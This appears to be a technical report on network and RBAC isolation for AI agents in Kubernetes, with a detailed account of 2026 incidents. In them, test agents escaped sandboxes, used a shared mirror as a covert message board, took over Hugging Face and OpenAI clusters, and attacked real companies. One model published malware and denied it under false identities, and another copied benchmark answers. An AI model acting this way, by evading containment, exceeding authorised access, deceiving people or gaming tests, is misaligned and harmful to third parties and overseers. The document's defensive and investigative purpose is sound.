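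If agents need a live mirror, its outgoing connections should go only to the package registries it serves. GitLab also recommends blocking the administrative and token-refresh routes, which a client that only downloads packages never uses, and watching for unusual traffic such as long connections or large uploads. Even this mirror may forward requests for package names that the agent invents, which gives the agent a narrow channel for sending data out. A stricter design gives the mirror no outgoing route and uses a separate job, which agents can't contact, to download approved packages and copy them to the mirror.

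Each run should have its own short-lived, read-only credential for the mirror. The operator can then trace requests to a run and revoke one agent's access without stopping the others. A shared credential with write access lets agents that can't connect to each other exchange files through the mirror. OpenAI's agents did this, and OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in July 2026. For high-risk workloads, it now prohibits internet access both directly and through other services, except for a cached service for specific workflows. It also enforces network isolation for these workloads separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster.

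### A policy with one permitted destination

Suppose an operator keeps agent pods in a namespace called agents and wants them to reach only a package mirror in a namespace called packages. Two policies express this:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
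kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-mirror
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          app: mirror
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8443
```

In each policy, the first two lines give the type of object, and `metadata` gives its name and the namespace it applies to. The rest of `default-deny-all` works as follows:

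- `podSelector: {}` is an empty selector, which matches every pod in the namespace, including pods created later.
- `policyTypes` lists both directions. Since no rules follow, the policy allows nothing in or out.

The policy `allow-mirror` then adds one permission:

- `role: agent` limits the permission to pods with that label.
- `policyTypes` lists only egress, so incoming connections remain blocked.
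- `namespaceSelector` picks the namespace packages, using a label that Kubernetes itself puts on every namespace and that nobody can change.
- `podSelector`, under the same dash, narrows this to pods labelled as the mirror.
- `ports` permits one TCP port, the one on which the mirror listens.

An extra dash in front of the last `podSelector` would turn the two conditions into alternatives. The agent could then connect on that port to any pod in the `packages` namespace, provided that pod's ingress rules permit it. The policy would also allow outgoing connections to any pod in the `agents` namespace that carries the mirror's label, but `default-deny-all` would still block them at the receiving pod.

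The harness can still run commands in the pod, because Kubernetes delivers them through the kubelet on the node, not over the pod network. If the packages namespace has a default-deny policy, it needs a matching ingress rule for the agents. DNS lookups will fail, so the operator adds the mirror's address through hostAliases.

Several routes remain open even when the plug-in enforces both policies correctly:

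- The pod can exchange traffic with its own node, which network policies always allow. Services on the node need authentication or a host firewall.
- The agent can use whatever the mirror can reach, if it finds a way to control the mirror.
- Kubernetes guarantees the ban only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, the main protocols for carrying data. Some plug-ins let others through, such as ICMP, which the ping command uses.
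- Anyone who can create policies in the namespace can add permissions, and neither of these policies will override them.

A pod also runs unprotected if it starts before the plug-in has processed a new policy, which may take a moment. The Kubernetes API doesn't show when the plug-in has finished. The operator should therefore create the policies first, then start a test pod with the agent's labels and confirm that it can reach the mirror but not an outside address, another pod or a public resolver.

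## How can one pod's permissions lead to control of a whole Kubernetes cluster?

If network rules let a pod contact the Kubernetes API server, the identity it presents determines what it can do there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing ran code in one pod at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrative and host-level access across several of the company's clusters.

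### The token inside the pod

Every Kubernetes namespace has a service account named default, and a pod uses it unless its description names another. The account's token is a file in the container, and any process that can read the file can use the token. Most workloads, such as compilers and test suites, don't need the token because they never contact the API server.

The token works only while the pod exists, and the kubelet renews it regularly. An old copy therefore eventually stops working, but an agent with a shell can read the current one.

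In a cluster that uses RBAC, a namespace's default service account can initially do little more than list the kinds of object the cluster supports. It becomes a risk when someone fixes a program's permission error by adding permissions to that account. Every pod in the namespace that isn't assigned another account then gets those permissions too, including any that runs an AI agent.

Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to false in the pod spec or on the service account keeps the token out of the container. If the two differ, the pod's setting applies. A pod that needs the API server should have its own service account, with only the permissions its program uses.

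### Roles and bindings

In RBAC, a role lists the actions it permits on each kind of object, and a binding gives the role to a user, a group or a service account. A Role applies within one namespace. A ClusterRole can apply to the whole cluster, depending on how the administrator binds it. As with network policies, roles can only add permissions.

Suppose an operator wants a coding agent to start test pods:

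```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: test-runner
  namespace: agents
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "delete"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: test-runner
  namespace: agents
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: coding-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
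  kind: Role
  name: test-runner
```

The empty `apiGroups` entry stands for Kubernetes' core objects, which include pods. `resources` and `verbs` allow only four operations, all on pods. In the binding, `subjects` names the agent's service account and `roleRef` names the role it receives. The role looks limited because it doesn't mention secrets, other namespaces or the nodes.

RBAC also has a safeguard against users expanding their own permissions. Nobody can write a role with permissions they lack, or bind a role that exceeds their own permissions, unless an administrator has given them the `escalate` or `bind` verb. This safeguard covers only roles and bindings, so the agent in the example can get around it by creating a pod.

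### Permission to create pods

Whoever creates a pod also writes its description, which can name any service account in the namespace and attach any secret stored there. Suppose the namespace `agents` also contains a service account called `deployer`, which can change objects throughout the cluster. When the coding agent asks for a pod that runs as `deployer`, Kubernetes checks whether the agent may create pods, but not whether it may use `deployer`. The kubelet then places `deployer`'s token in the new pod, where the agent's code can read it.

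The agent therefore effectively has the combined permissions of every service account in the namespace. If nothing blocks privileged pods or hostPath volumes, it can also take over the node the new pod runs on and read the tokens and secrets of every other pod there.

Permission to create a Deployment, a Job or any other object that produces pods is equivalent to permission to create pods directly. Permission to run commands in existing pods also lets the holder act under those pods' identities. Direct access to the kubelet is worse in one respect, because commands sent that way bypass admission control and the API server's audit log.

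The best solution is to remove the agent's permission to create pods and have the harness create them from a fixed template set by the operator. If the agent has to create pods itself, they belong in a separate namespace with no secrets and no other service accounts with permissions. Admission control has to reject privileged pods and host mounts in that namespace.

### Permission to read secrets

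Kubernetes stores passwords, keys and tokens in objects called Secrets and returns them in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Permission to get, list or watch Secrets is enough to read their contents. Operators sometimes grant list in the mistaken belief that it shows only names.

How much control this gives depends on what the secrets open. A database password opens one database, but a signing key lets its holder make tokens that other services accept as genuine, possibly in any user's name. Changing the users' passwords doesn't stop this forgery, so the operator has to replace the key.

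A program normally needs one or two secrets. The operator can attach them directly to its pod, so its service account needs no permission to read secrets. If the program has to fetch a secret through the API, its role can grant access to that secret alone. A signing key should stay in a key-management service that signs on request and never releases the key.

A related permission lets an account request tokens for other service accounts. Controllers, the programs that keep a cluster running, sometimes need this permission, but an agent's service account doesn't. Operators should treat granting it as equivalent to granting all the permissions of the accounts it covers.

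### The group that bypasses RBAC

The system:masters group is built into the API server's code. The server approves every request from the group's members without consulting RBAC, so changing roles or deleting bindings doesn't reduce their access. Reviewing roles and bindings doesn't show who belongs to the group either, because membership comes from the login method, such as a client certificate or a mapping from cloud accounts. Kubernetes can't revoke a single client certificate, so a leaked one that carries this group works until it expires or the operator replaces the certificate authority that signed it.

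Administrators sometimes put a management tool in system:masters so that it never fails with a permission error. They should instead give the tool a role that covers only its actual tasks. If a person needs full control, an administrator can bind them to the built-in cluster-admin role and delete the binding the same day. A single system:masters credential, kept offline, is enough for emergencies.

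### The node's cloud identity

A node in a public cloud usually has an identity, which it uses to fetch images, attach disks and join the cluster. It gets temporary credentials for this identity from the metadata service, an internal address that requires no password. A pod's requests leave through the node, so the metadata service treats them as the node's own. Unless something blocks the address, code in the pod can fetch the node's credentials and do whatever the node is allowed to do in the cloud account. In some managed clusters, the same credentials can also be used to log in to the API server as the node.

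A default-deny egress policy should block this route, but network plug-ins differ in how they treat the metadata service's address, so operators need to test access to it separately. On Amazon's cloud, the operator can limit how many network hops a reply from the metadata service may travel. A limit of one stops the reply before it reaches a pod with its own network namespace, but not a pod that uses host networking. Pods that need cloud access can get their own identity with narrow permissions through what the providers call workload identity. The node's identity should still have few permissions, because some system pods need host networking.

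### OpenAI's test environment and its early warnings

The July 2026 incident involved nearly all of these permissions, at two companies. It began in OpenAI's research environment, which created a separate container for each training or evaluation run. The agent in each container had tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, while OpenAI controlled the network separately. The containers got packages from an internal mirror running Artifactory, JFrog's repository manager. Many of the runs used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI's table of events lists it as a reader credential, but agents could also use it to write files to the server without exploiting any flaw.

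The first warnings came from tasks that nobody could solve offline. On 8 May a training task referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material, but left a file behind. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database left a note on Artifactory asking for it. The next day other agents began finding such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Some also reached it through OpenAI's web cache and used six Hugging Face tokens that their owners had exposed publicly. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access.

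On 26 June the problem spread to an evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that normally block such work. Agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in how Artifactory renews tokens and became administrators of the server. They later installed plug-ins that let them run commands on it.

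The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about port scanning in the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. It continued for another week, until the volume of the agents' activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July.

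OpenAI then found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. On 5 and 6 July it brought up a replacement server, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable paths. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the message board was, although the 27 June responders had already described it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

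The tasks encouraged the agents to look for other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

### Back on the internet within a day

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an attempt succeeded, and an agent opened the public bug tracker of an open-source project. Later that day, agents rebuilt the message board. They could no longer leave notes in files, so they wrote them in folder names.

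On 9 July two agents separately obtained root on the virtual machine in which their sandbox ran. OpenAI hasn't said how. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but the outbound network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to contact. Other agents had already reached the internet the day before without root on the virtual machine, so even a perfect container would not have kept them offline.

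Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of segregation, in which isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access. That is a fair description of the design, but the flaws in Artifactory were unknown at the time, and someone reviewing only its settings would have seen a package mirror working as OpenAI intended.

### From one worker to several clusters

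Once online, agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the work against Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model running with reduced safeguards, did a smaller part. The agents used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login as their base. They gained root in that customer's container, though Modal says its platform's isolation held.

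The agents got in through Hugging Face's dataset processing, which runs in pods. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary of the two flaws. One made a worker return its own files, including secrets and tokens from the pod's environment, and the other made a worker run code from a dataset's configuration. OpenAI's report confirms that agents had run code on 41 production workers by the end.

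Getting from a worker to the cluster required few further software flaws, as far as the published accounts show:

- The metadata service answered requests from the workers and supplied temporary credentials for the node.
- An agent on one worker was able to request service-account tokens and contact the kubelet. It used this to enter a privileged workload and from there became root on the node.
- A worker's service account could read a secret belonging to the tool that Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. With the credential in it, an agent listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtained administrator-equivalent access to a cluster.
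- Early on 12 July, an agent started a privileged pod in a separate sandbox cluster, with the host's network, processes and filesystem. Another agent created a pod in a second connected cluster.

Agents also copied Kubernetes secrets, which gave them database passwords, cloud keys, tokens for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services. One secret was a key for the company's VPN, its private network for staff. They used it to enroll the machine on Modal as if it belonged to Hugging Face and got past the network restrictions around the source code. They downloaded four private code repositories. In one, they proposed a change and triggered an automated build, but nobody merged the change.

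One GPT-5.6 agent that held a node's credentials could read that node and its pod, but the API server refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets. This fits how Kubernetes normally works, since a node can read only the secrets of pods assigned to it. Leaving the metadata service reachable was a serious error, but it did not by itself give that agent control of the cluster.

The access tool's credential did far more damage. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an Italian summary of Hugging Face's report, describes a shared credential bound to system:masters, probably the one that OpenAI says an agent took from the access tool. OpenAI describes the resulting access as administrator-equivalent but also as a read-only inventory. Membership of system:masters isn't read-only, so "read-only" may describe what the agent did at that point rather than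 what the credential allowed.

OpenAI says an agent also used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a storage token and download a 731 MB private file. Agents were reading production secrets at the time, so the signing material may have been among them, but OpenAI doesn't say where the agents found it.

The damage to customers was small by comparison. Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets and some operational records of search queries. The datasets all appeared to be related to the benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company closed the two routes in, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced credentials and introduced stricter admission controls.

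### OpenAI's own cluster

On 13 July agents had also used another Artifactory flaw to steal the key the server uses to sign administrator tokens. They left a copy in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone on the network could read without a login. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the copy, forged a new administrator token and took over the server again. The key still worked because OpenAI had not noticed the theft.

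Also on 19 July, agents escaped from one of Artifactory's containers to its node through a kernel flaw that was already public, CVE-2026-53362. From there they obtained cluster-admin in OpenAI's managed Kubernetes service and created privileged pods. They had used an identity with access to Kubernetes secrets to issue tokens for the cluster's controllers. They also took credentials from a compromised worker's disk that gave them access to 956 secrets in a cloud secrets store. Load balancers they created may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure to the internet.

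A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned task in the way the benchmark intended. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert.

None of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but it led OpenAI to evidence of the attack. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies compared their evidence.

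### Dates and details that differ

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's dates are consistent but cover different periods. Hugging Face used logs from the machine on Modal to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Its *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of those logs, begins with the agent still confined to that outside sandbox. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July. The first worker returned its files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last logged action. Akamai, a network-security company, likewise gives two and a half days in its analysis, *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*.

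OpenAI records the first code execution on the Modal machine at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first logged action. Hugging Face's count includes submissions to the application that ran on that machine, so its earliest entries may be attempts that ran no code.

JFrog and OpenAI at first seemed to disagree about how many flaws there were. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted in July that OpenAI had described one unknown flaw in its package proxy, while JFrog had described several. OpenAI's August report confirms that there were several, with separate flaws in token renewal, the fetching of outside content, the image cache and the handling of Ruby packages.

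The access the agents needed beforehand depends on the date, and JFrog had not specified it. In June they used the shared credential. OpenAI removed it from new runs on 5 and 6 July, but that did not keep the agents out. OpenAI's table shows them using Artifactory anonymously from 8 July. On 9 July they got the server to issue anonymous tokens valid for a year, but tried and failed to turn these into administrator rights. OpenAI doesn't say whether someone had switched anonymous access on or a flaw allowed it.

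*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, also a nonprofit. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes. He says they found a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal solutions. Among so many agents, there may have been attempts both to steal solutions and to get the cheat accepted.

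The investigators studied the agents' behaviour, so the companies' own accounts are the only source for most of the settings described here. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the investigation's terms and limited its scope to a single week. Greenblatt gives that week as 7–13 July, while the full report lists 26 June to 13 July.

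### Which correction would have stopped each step

Akamai argues that none of the techniques in the attack would have surprised a security tester in 2015. This is truer of the part of the attack at Hugging Face than of the part at OpenAI. The agents needed previously unknown flaws to leave OpenAI's environment, but once they could run code on a Hugging Face worker, they relied mostly on permissions and reachable services that an administrator could have found and changed beforehand.

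Gaining root on Hugging Face's node is the hardest step to trace to a specific misconfiguration. Akamai attributes it to a new privileged pod, which admission control would have refused. OpenAI says a privileged workload was entered, and if that workload was already running, admission control would not have helped. The right to request tokens may have come from the pod's service account or from the node's identity, which can request tokens for the pods on its own node. If it came from the node's identity, blocking the metadata service would have prevented the token requests as well.

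| Step | Software flaw or configuration error | Single correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in separate OpenAI runs exchange notes and credentials | Configuration: agents could write to the shared mirror | Refuse all writes from agents |
| Agents become administrators of Artifactory, 26 June | Flaw: token renewal accepted a forged token | Block token renewal for agents |
| Root on the sandbox's virtual machine, 9 July | Not disclosed | None can be named |
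| Internet access through Artifactory, from 8 July | Both: a flaw let agents choose what it fetched, and it could contact arbitrary sites | Let the mirror contact only its package registries |
| Hugging Face worker returns its own files, 11 July | Flaw: the data loader opened local files that a dataset named | Refuse such references in datasets |
| Commands run on Hugging Face workers, 11 July | Flaw: the loader ran code in a dataset's configuration | Process templates without letting them run code |
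| Node's cloud credentials | Configuration: pods could reach the metadata service | Block it for pods |
| Root on a Hugging Face node | Configuration: a worker could get tokens that opened a privileged workload | Withhold token requests from the worker's service account, or block the metadata service if the node's identity was used |
| Administrator-equivalent access to a cluster | Configuration: a worker could read the access tool's secret | Give the worker's service account no access to secrets |
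| Privileged pod in another Hugging Face cluster | Configuration: the cluster accepted it | Refuse privileged pods and host mounts at admission |
| Entry to the VPN and the source code | Configuration: a stolen key was enough to enrol an outside machine | Require approval for each new machine |
| Forged storage token | Probably configuration: agents could obtain the signing key | Keep the key in a service that never releases it |
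| Root on OpenAI's Artifactory node, 19 July | Flaw, already public: the node's kernel was vulnerable | Install the kernel fix |
| Cluster-admin at OpenAI, 19 July | Configuration: an identity with access to secrets could issue controllers' tokens | Remove that permission |

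## What happened when laboratories' test environments were set up wrongly?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed previously unknown flaws to escape containment. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts that case with incidents at Meta and Anthropic, where configuration errors had left models connected to the internet. Most of the cases below happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Because these exercises reward finding unexpected ways in, an agent is likely to find any faulty setting.

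### An exposed Docker engine in 2024

OpenAI (2024) described the earliest well-known case, which didn't involve the internet, in the system card for o1, a report on the model's risks and tests. An early version of o1 was supposed to exploit a program in another container, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept that container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it treated the failure as a possible DNS problem and scanned the network. Instead of its target, it found the host's Docker API, which a misconfiguration had left open.

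The model used the API to find the broken container and tried to work out what was wrong with it. When that failed, it started a new copy with a changed start-up command that displayed the flag, as ZME Science describes. It never exploited the program the exercise was about.

OpenAI classed this as reward hacking, which means meeting the stated goal in an easier way than the designers intended. It considered the behaviour benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model gathered more access once its goal had become impossible. The host was a virtual machine, and OpenAI didn't rely on Docker's isolation for security. The system card reports no access to anything beyond that machine. Closing the Docker engine's network port would have prevented the episode.

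### One contractor and four laboratories

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached the internet from its test environments during exercises that should have been offline, and broke into real organisations.

Anthropic seems to have discovered the problem first. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Anthropic's incidents go back to April, so the connection was open for about three months before anyone noticed, although TechRadar's *Google’s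 Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* suggests that Google's incidents, from May, may have been the earliest.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular says Google's case involved the same issue as the others and that it has fixed all known problems on its side. The companies don't name the setting at fault in these statements, so other operators can't check their own systems for it.

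Invented names made the mistake worse. In an offline exercise, a made-up company's name can lead only to a simulated machine, but an agent with internet access can look up the name and find a real business. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company or website. They may be describing the same exercise, although none of them says so. Designers can avoid such collisions by using addresses ending in .test, which internet standards reserve for testing, though this makes the exercise somewhat less realistic.

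### What the Claude models did

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, three organisations in all. These figures don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because Anthropic selected runs in which internet access was possible and doesn't say how many actually had it.

In all six runs, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products.

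Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. In four runs of one exercise, it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company of the same name online and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never made it stop. In two runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

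Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because the exercise included instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a package of that name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, even though that was the correct year.

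The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have revealed the problem sooner. It promised continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, better investigation tools and stricter checks on contractors, and it is discussing an independent review with METR. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company later paused some training.

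### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI (2026) gives a similar account of its own tests at Irregular. Its models had also been told they had no internet access. One mistook a real website for the simulated target, exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to the environment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

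Meta disclosed much less. It said in a statement on 5 August that Irregular's error gave a Muse Spark model internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the victim's internal systems. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague. The statement gives outsiders little basis for judging whether the model noticed that its target was real.

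Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that a Gemini model guessed passwords until it got into one company's system. In two other runs, it found credentials in public code repositories and used them to get into two more companies' systems. Google knew about the three cases from late July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

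Google argued that the events did not warrant disclosure, because the model did no damage and withdrew once it recognised that the company was real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately". This defence rests on what the model did after it entered a system that nobody had authorised it to enter, and critics quoted by Rediff called that entry a serious breakdown in containment. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing processes, but Adkins did not say what they were.

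### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the defensive cybersecurity skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an environment built with Inspect. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier expected the environment to prevent outside access, but it allowed some DNS lookups and encrypted web traffic, including connections to the code-hosting site GitHub. Kimi K3 tested its connections, copied the benchmark's public repository from GitHub and looked up the solutions, but didn't attack anyone.

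The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) describes the outbound connection simply as open, but Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, says the environment blocked most other sites. If Paganini is right, the environment had a filter that wrongly allowed access to the repository with the answers.

Frontier called this a leak in the sandbox, and some reports linked the leak to Inspect. UK AISI, which publishes Inspect, called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure the tool themselves. Forkast notes that Inspect's Docker sandbox restricts internet access by default, but a user's settings can override this. Frontier says it did not enable access intentionally. Both statements can be true, since a user can override the default without realising it.

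Frontier also concluded that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models. This case is weak evidence for that, because UK AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in July 2026 tried to cheat. Frontier has a stronger point about availability, since anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without its developer's supervision. Frontier recommends blocking the network by default, permitting as few connections as possible, and checking how a model got its answer as well as whether the answer is correct.

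### An open connection by choice

UK AISI had its own incident a few days before this dispute. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models through two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

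UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it apparently believed, wrongly, was connected to its task. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. According to the technical report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), it then had a second account vouch for the code, timing the comment to look independent. A maintainer rejected the change.

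Agents in different runs also helped one another, as the agents at OpenAI had done. One left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public.

UK AISI noticed the activity when its general security monitoring picked up traffic to Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier and nobody had been watching the runs live. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

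That last change addresses a configuration error that UK AISI did make. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. The mistake can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Incidents in September and October

In OpenAI's DNS incident of 20 September, the agent turned to the unrestricted resolver only after the web proxy had refused its request. Anthropic's prompts had given Claude false information about its internet access, but nobody had misinformed OpenAI's agent about its own.

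More cases became public in October, several of them from months earlier:

- The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its data service. Willison thinks these were probably the same agents, or similar ones, as those that used a German programming wiki as a message board from May. eSecurity Planet puts the suspected agent edits in that earlier case at about 17,000.
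- OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that, since a breach involving Medicare, staff have had extra monitoring that lets them stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't.
- Anthropic disclosed that its agents had been active on outside websites. Two sources told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

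An agent can write to a website by submitting a form as well as by editing a wiki page, so an operator who wants it only to read has to control both which sites it can open and what it can submit.

### Faulty isolation or faulty conduct?

Some commentators see these incidents as ordinary isolation failures. Kerns (2026) says in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details of Google's case point to human error. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that UK AISI's agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and disabled classifiers.

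Anthropic and OpenAI interpret their incidents differently. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI puts more weight on the models' behavior, and its account of the Hugging Face attack says that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI's technical report also draws lessons about reward hacking and persistence, separately from the security lessons. Training may have contributed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment.

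One way to test the two explanations is to ask whether a correct setting would have been enough and what the agent did when it had reason to stop.

| Case | Setting that would have prevented it | Reason to stop | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Engine API closed to the network | The intended target was not running | Got the flag through the API |
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | No outside connection | It recognised a real company's system | Continued |
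| Mythos 5 at Irregular | No outside connection | It reasoned that this might be a real attack | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's research model at Irregular | No outside connection | The machine had no link to the exercise | Stopped |
| Gemini at Irregular | No outside connection | It recognised real companies | Stopped, according to Google |
| Kimi K3 | GitHub blocked | Most other sites were blocked | Copied the answers |
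| OpenAI's agent, 20 September | DNS resolver limited to approved names | The proxy refused its request | Found another route |
| Mythos 5 at UK AISI | Downloads only, from approved sites | Someone publicly identified its code as malware | Denied it and used a false identity |

The second column supports the isolation explanation, since closing one route would have prevented each incident. An operator can close a route without knowing the model's motives. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way because it began with unknown flaws.

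Isolation doesn't explain the differences in the last column. Three Claude models had the same kind of connection and the same false information, but only one stopped on its own after recognising a real target. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, because each model faced a different exercise. UK AISI's figures are somewhat better evidence, because all seven models had open internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. These numbers are still small, and the faulty prompt may not have affected every model equally.

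Anthropic defends its models mainly on the grounds that they had been misinformed. This is convincing for the early part of each run, when the exercise had led them to expect a realistic target. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that the systems were real and carried on. The false statement may also have made it easier for the models to dismiss later evidence, as when Mythos 5 took a correct date as proof of a simulation.

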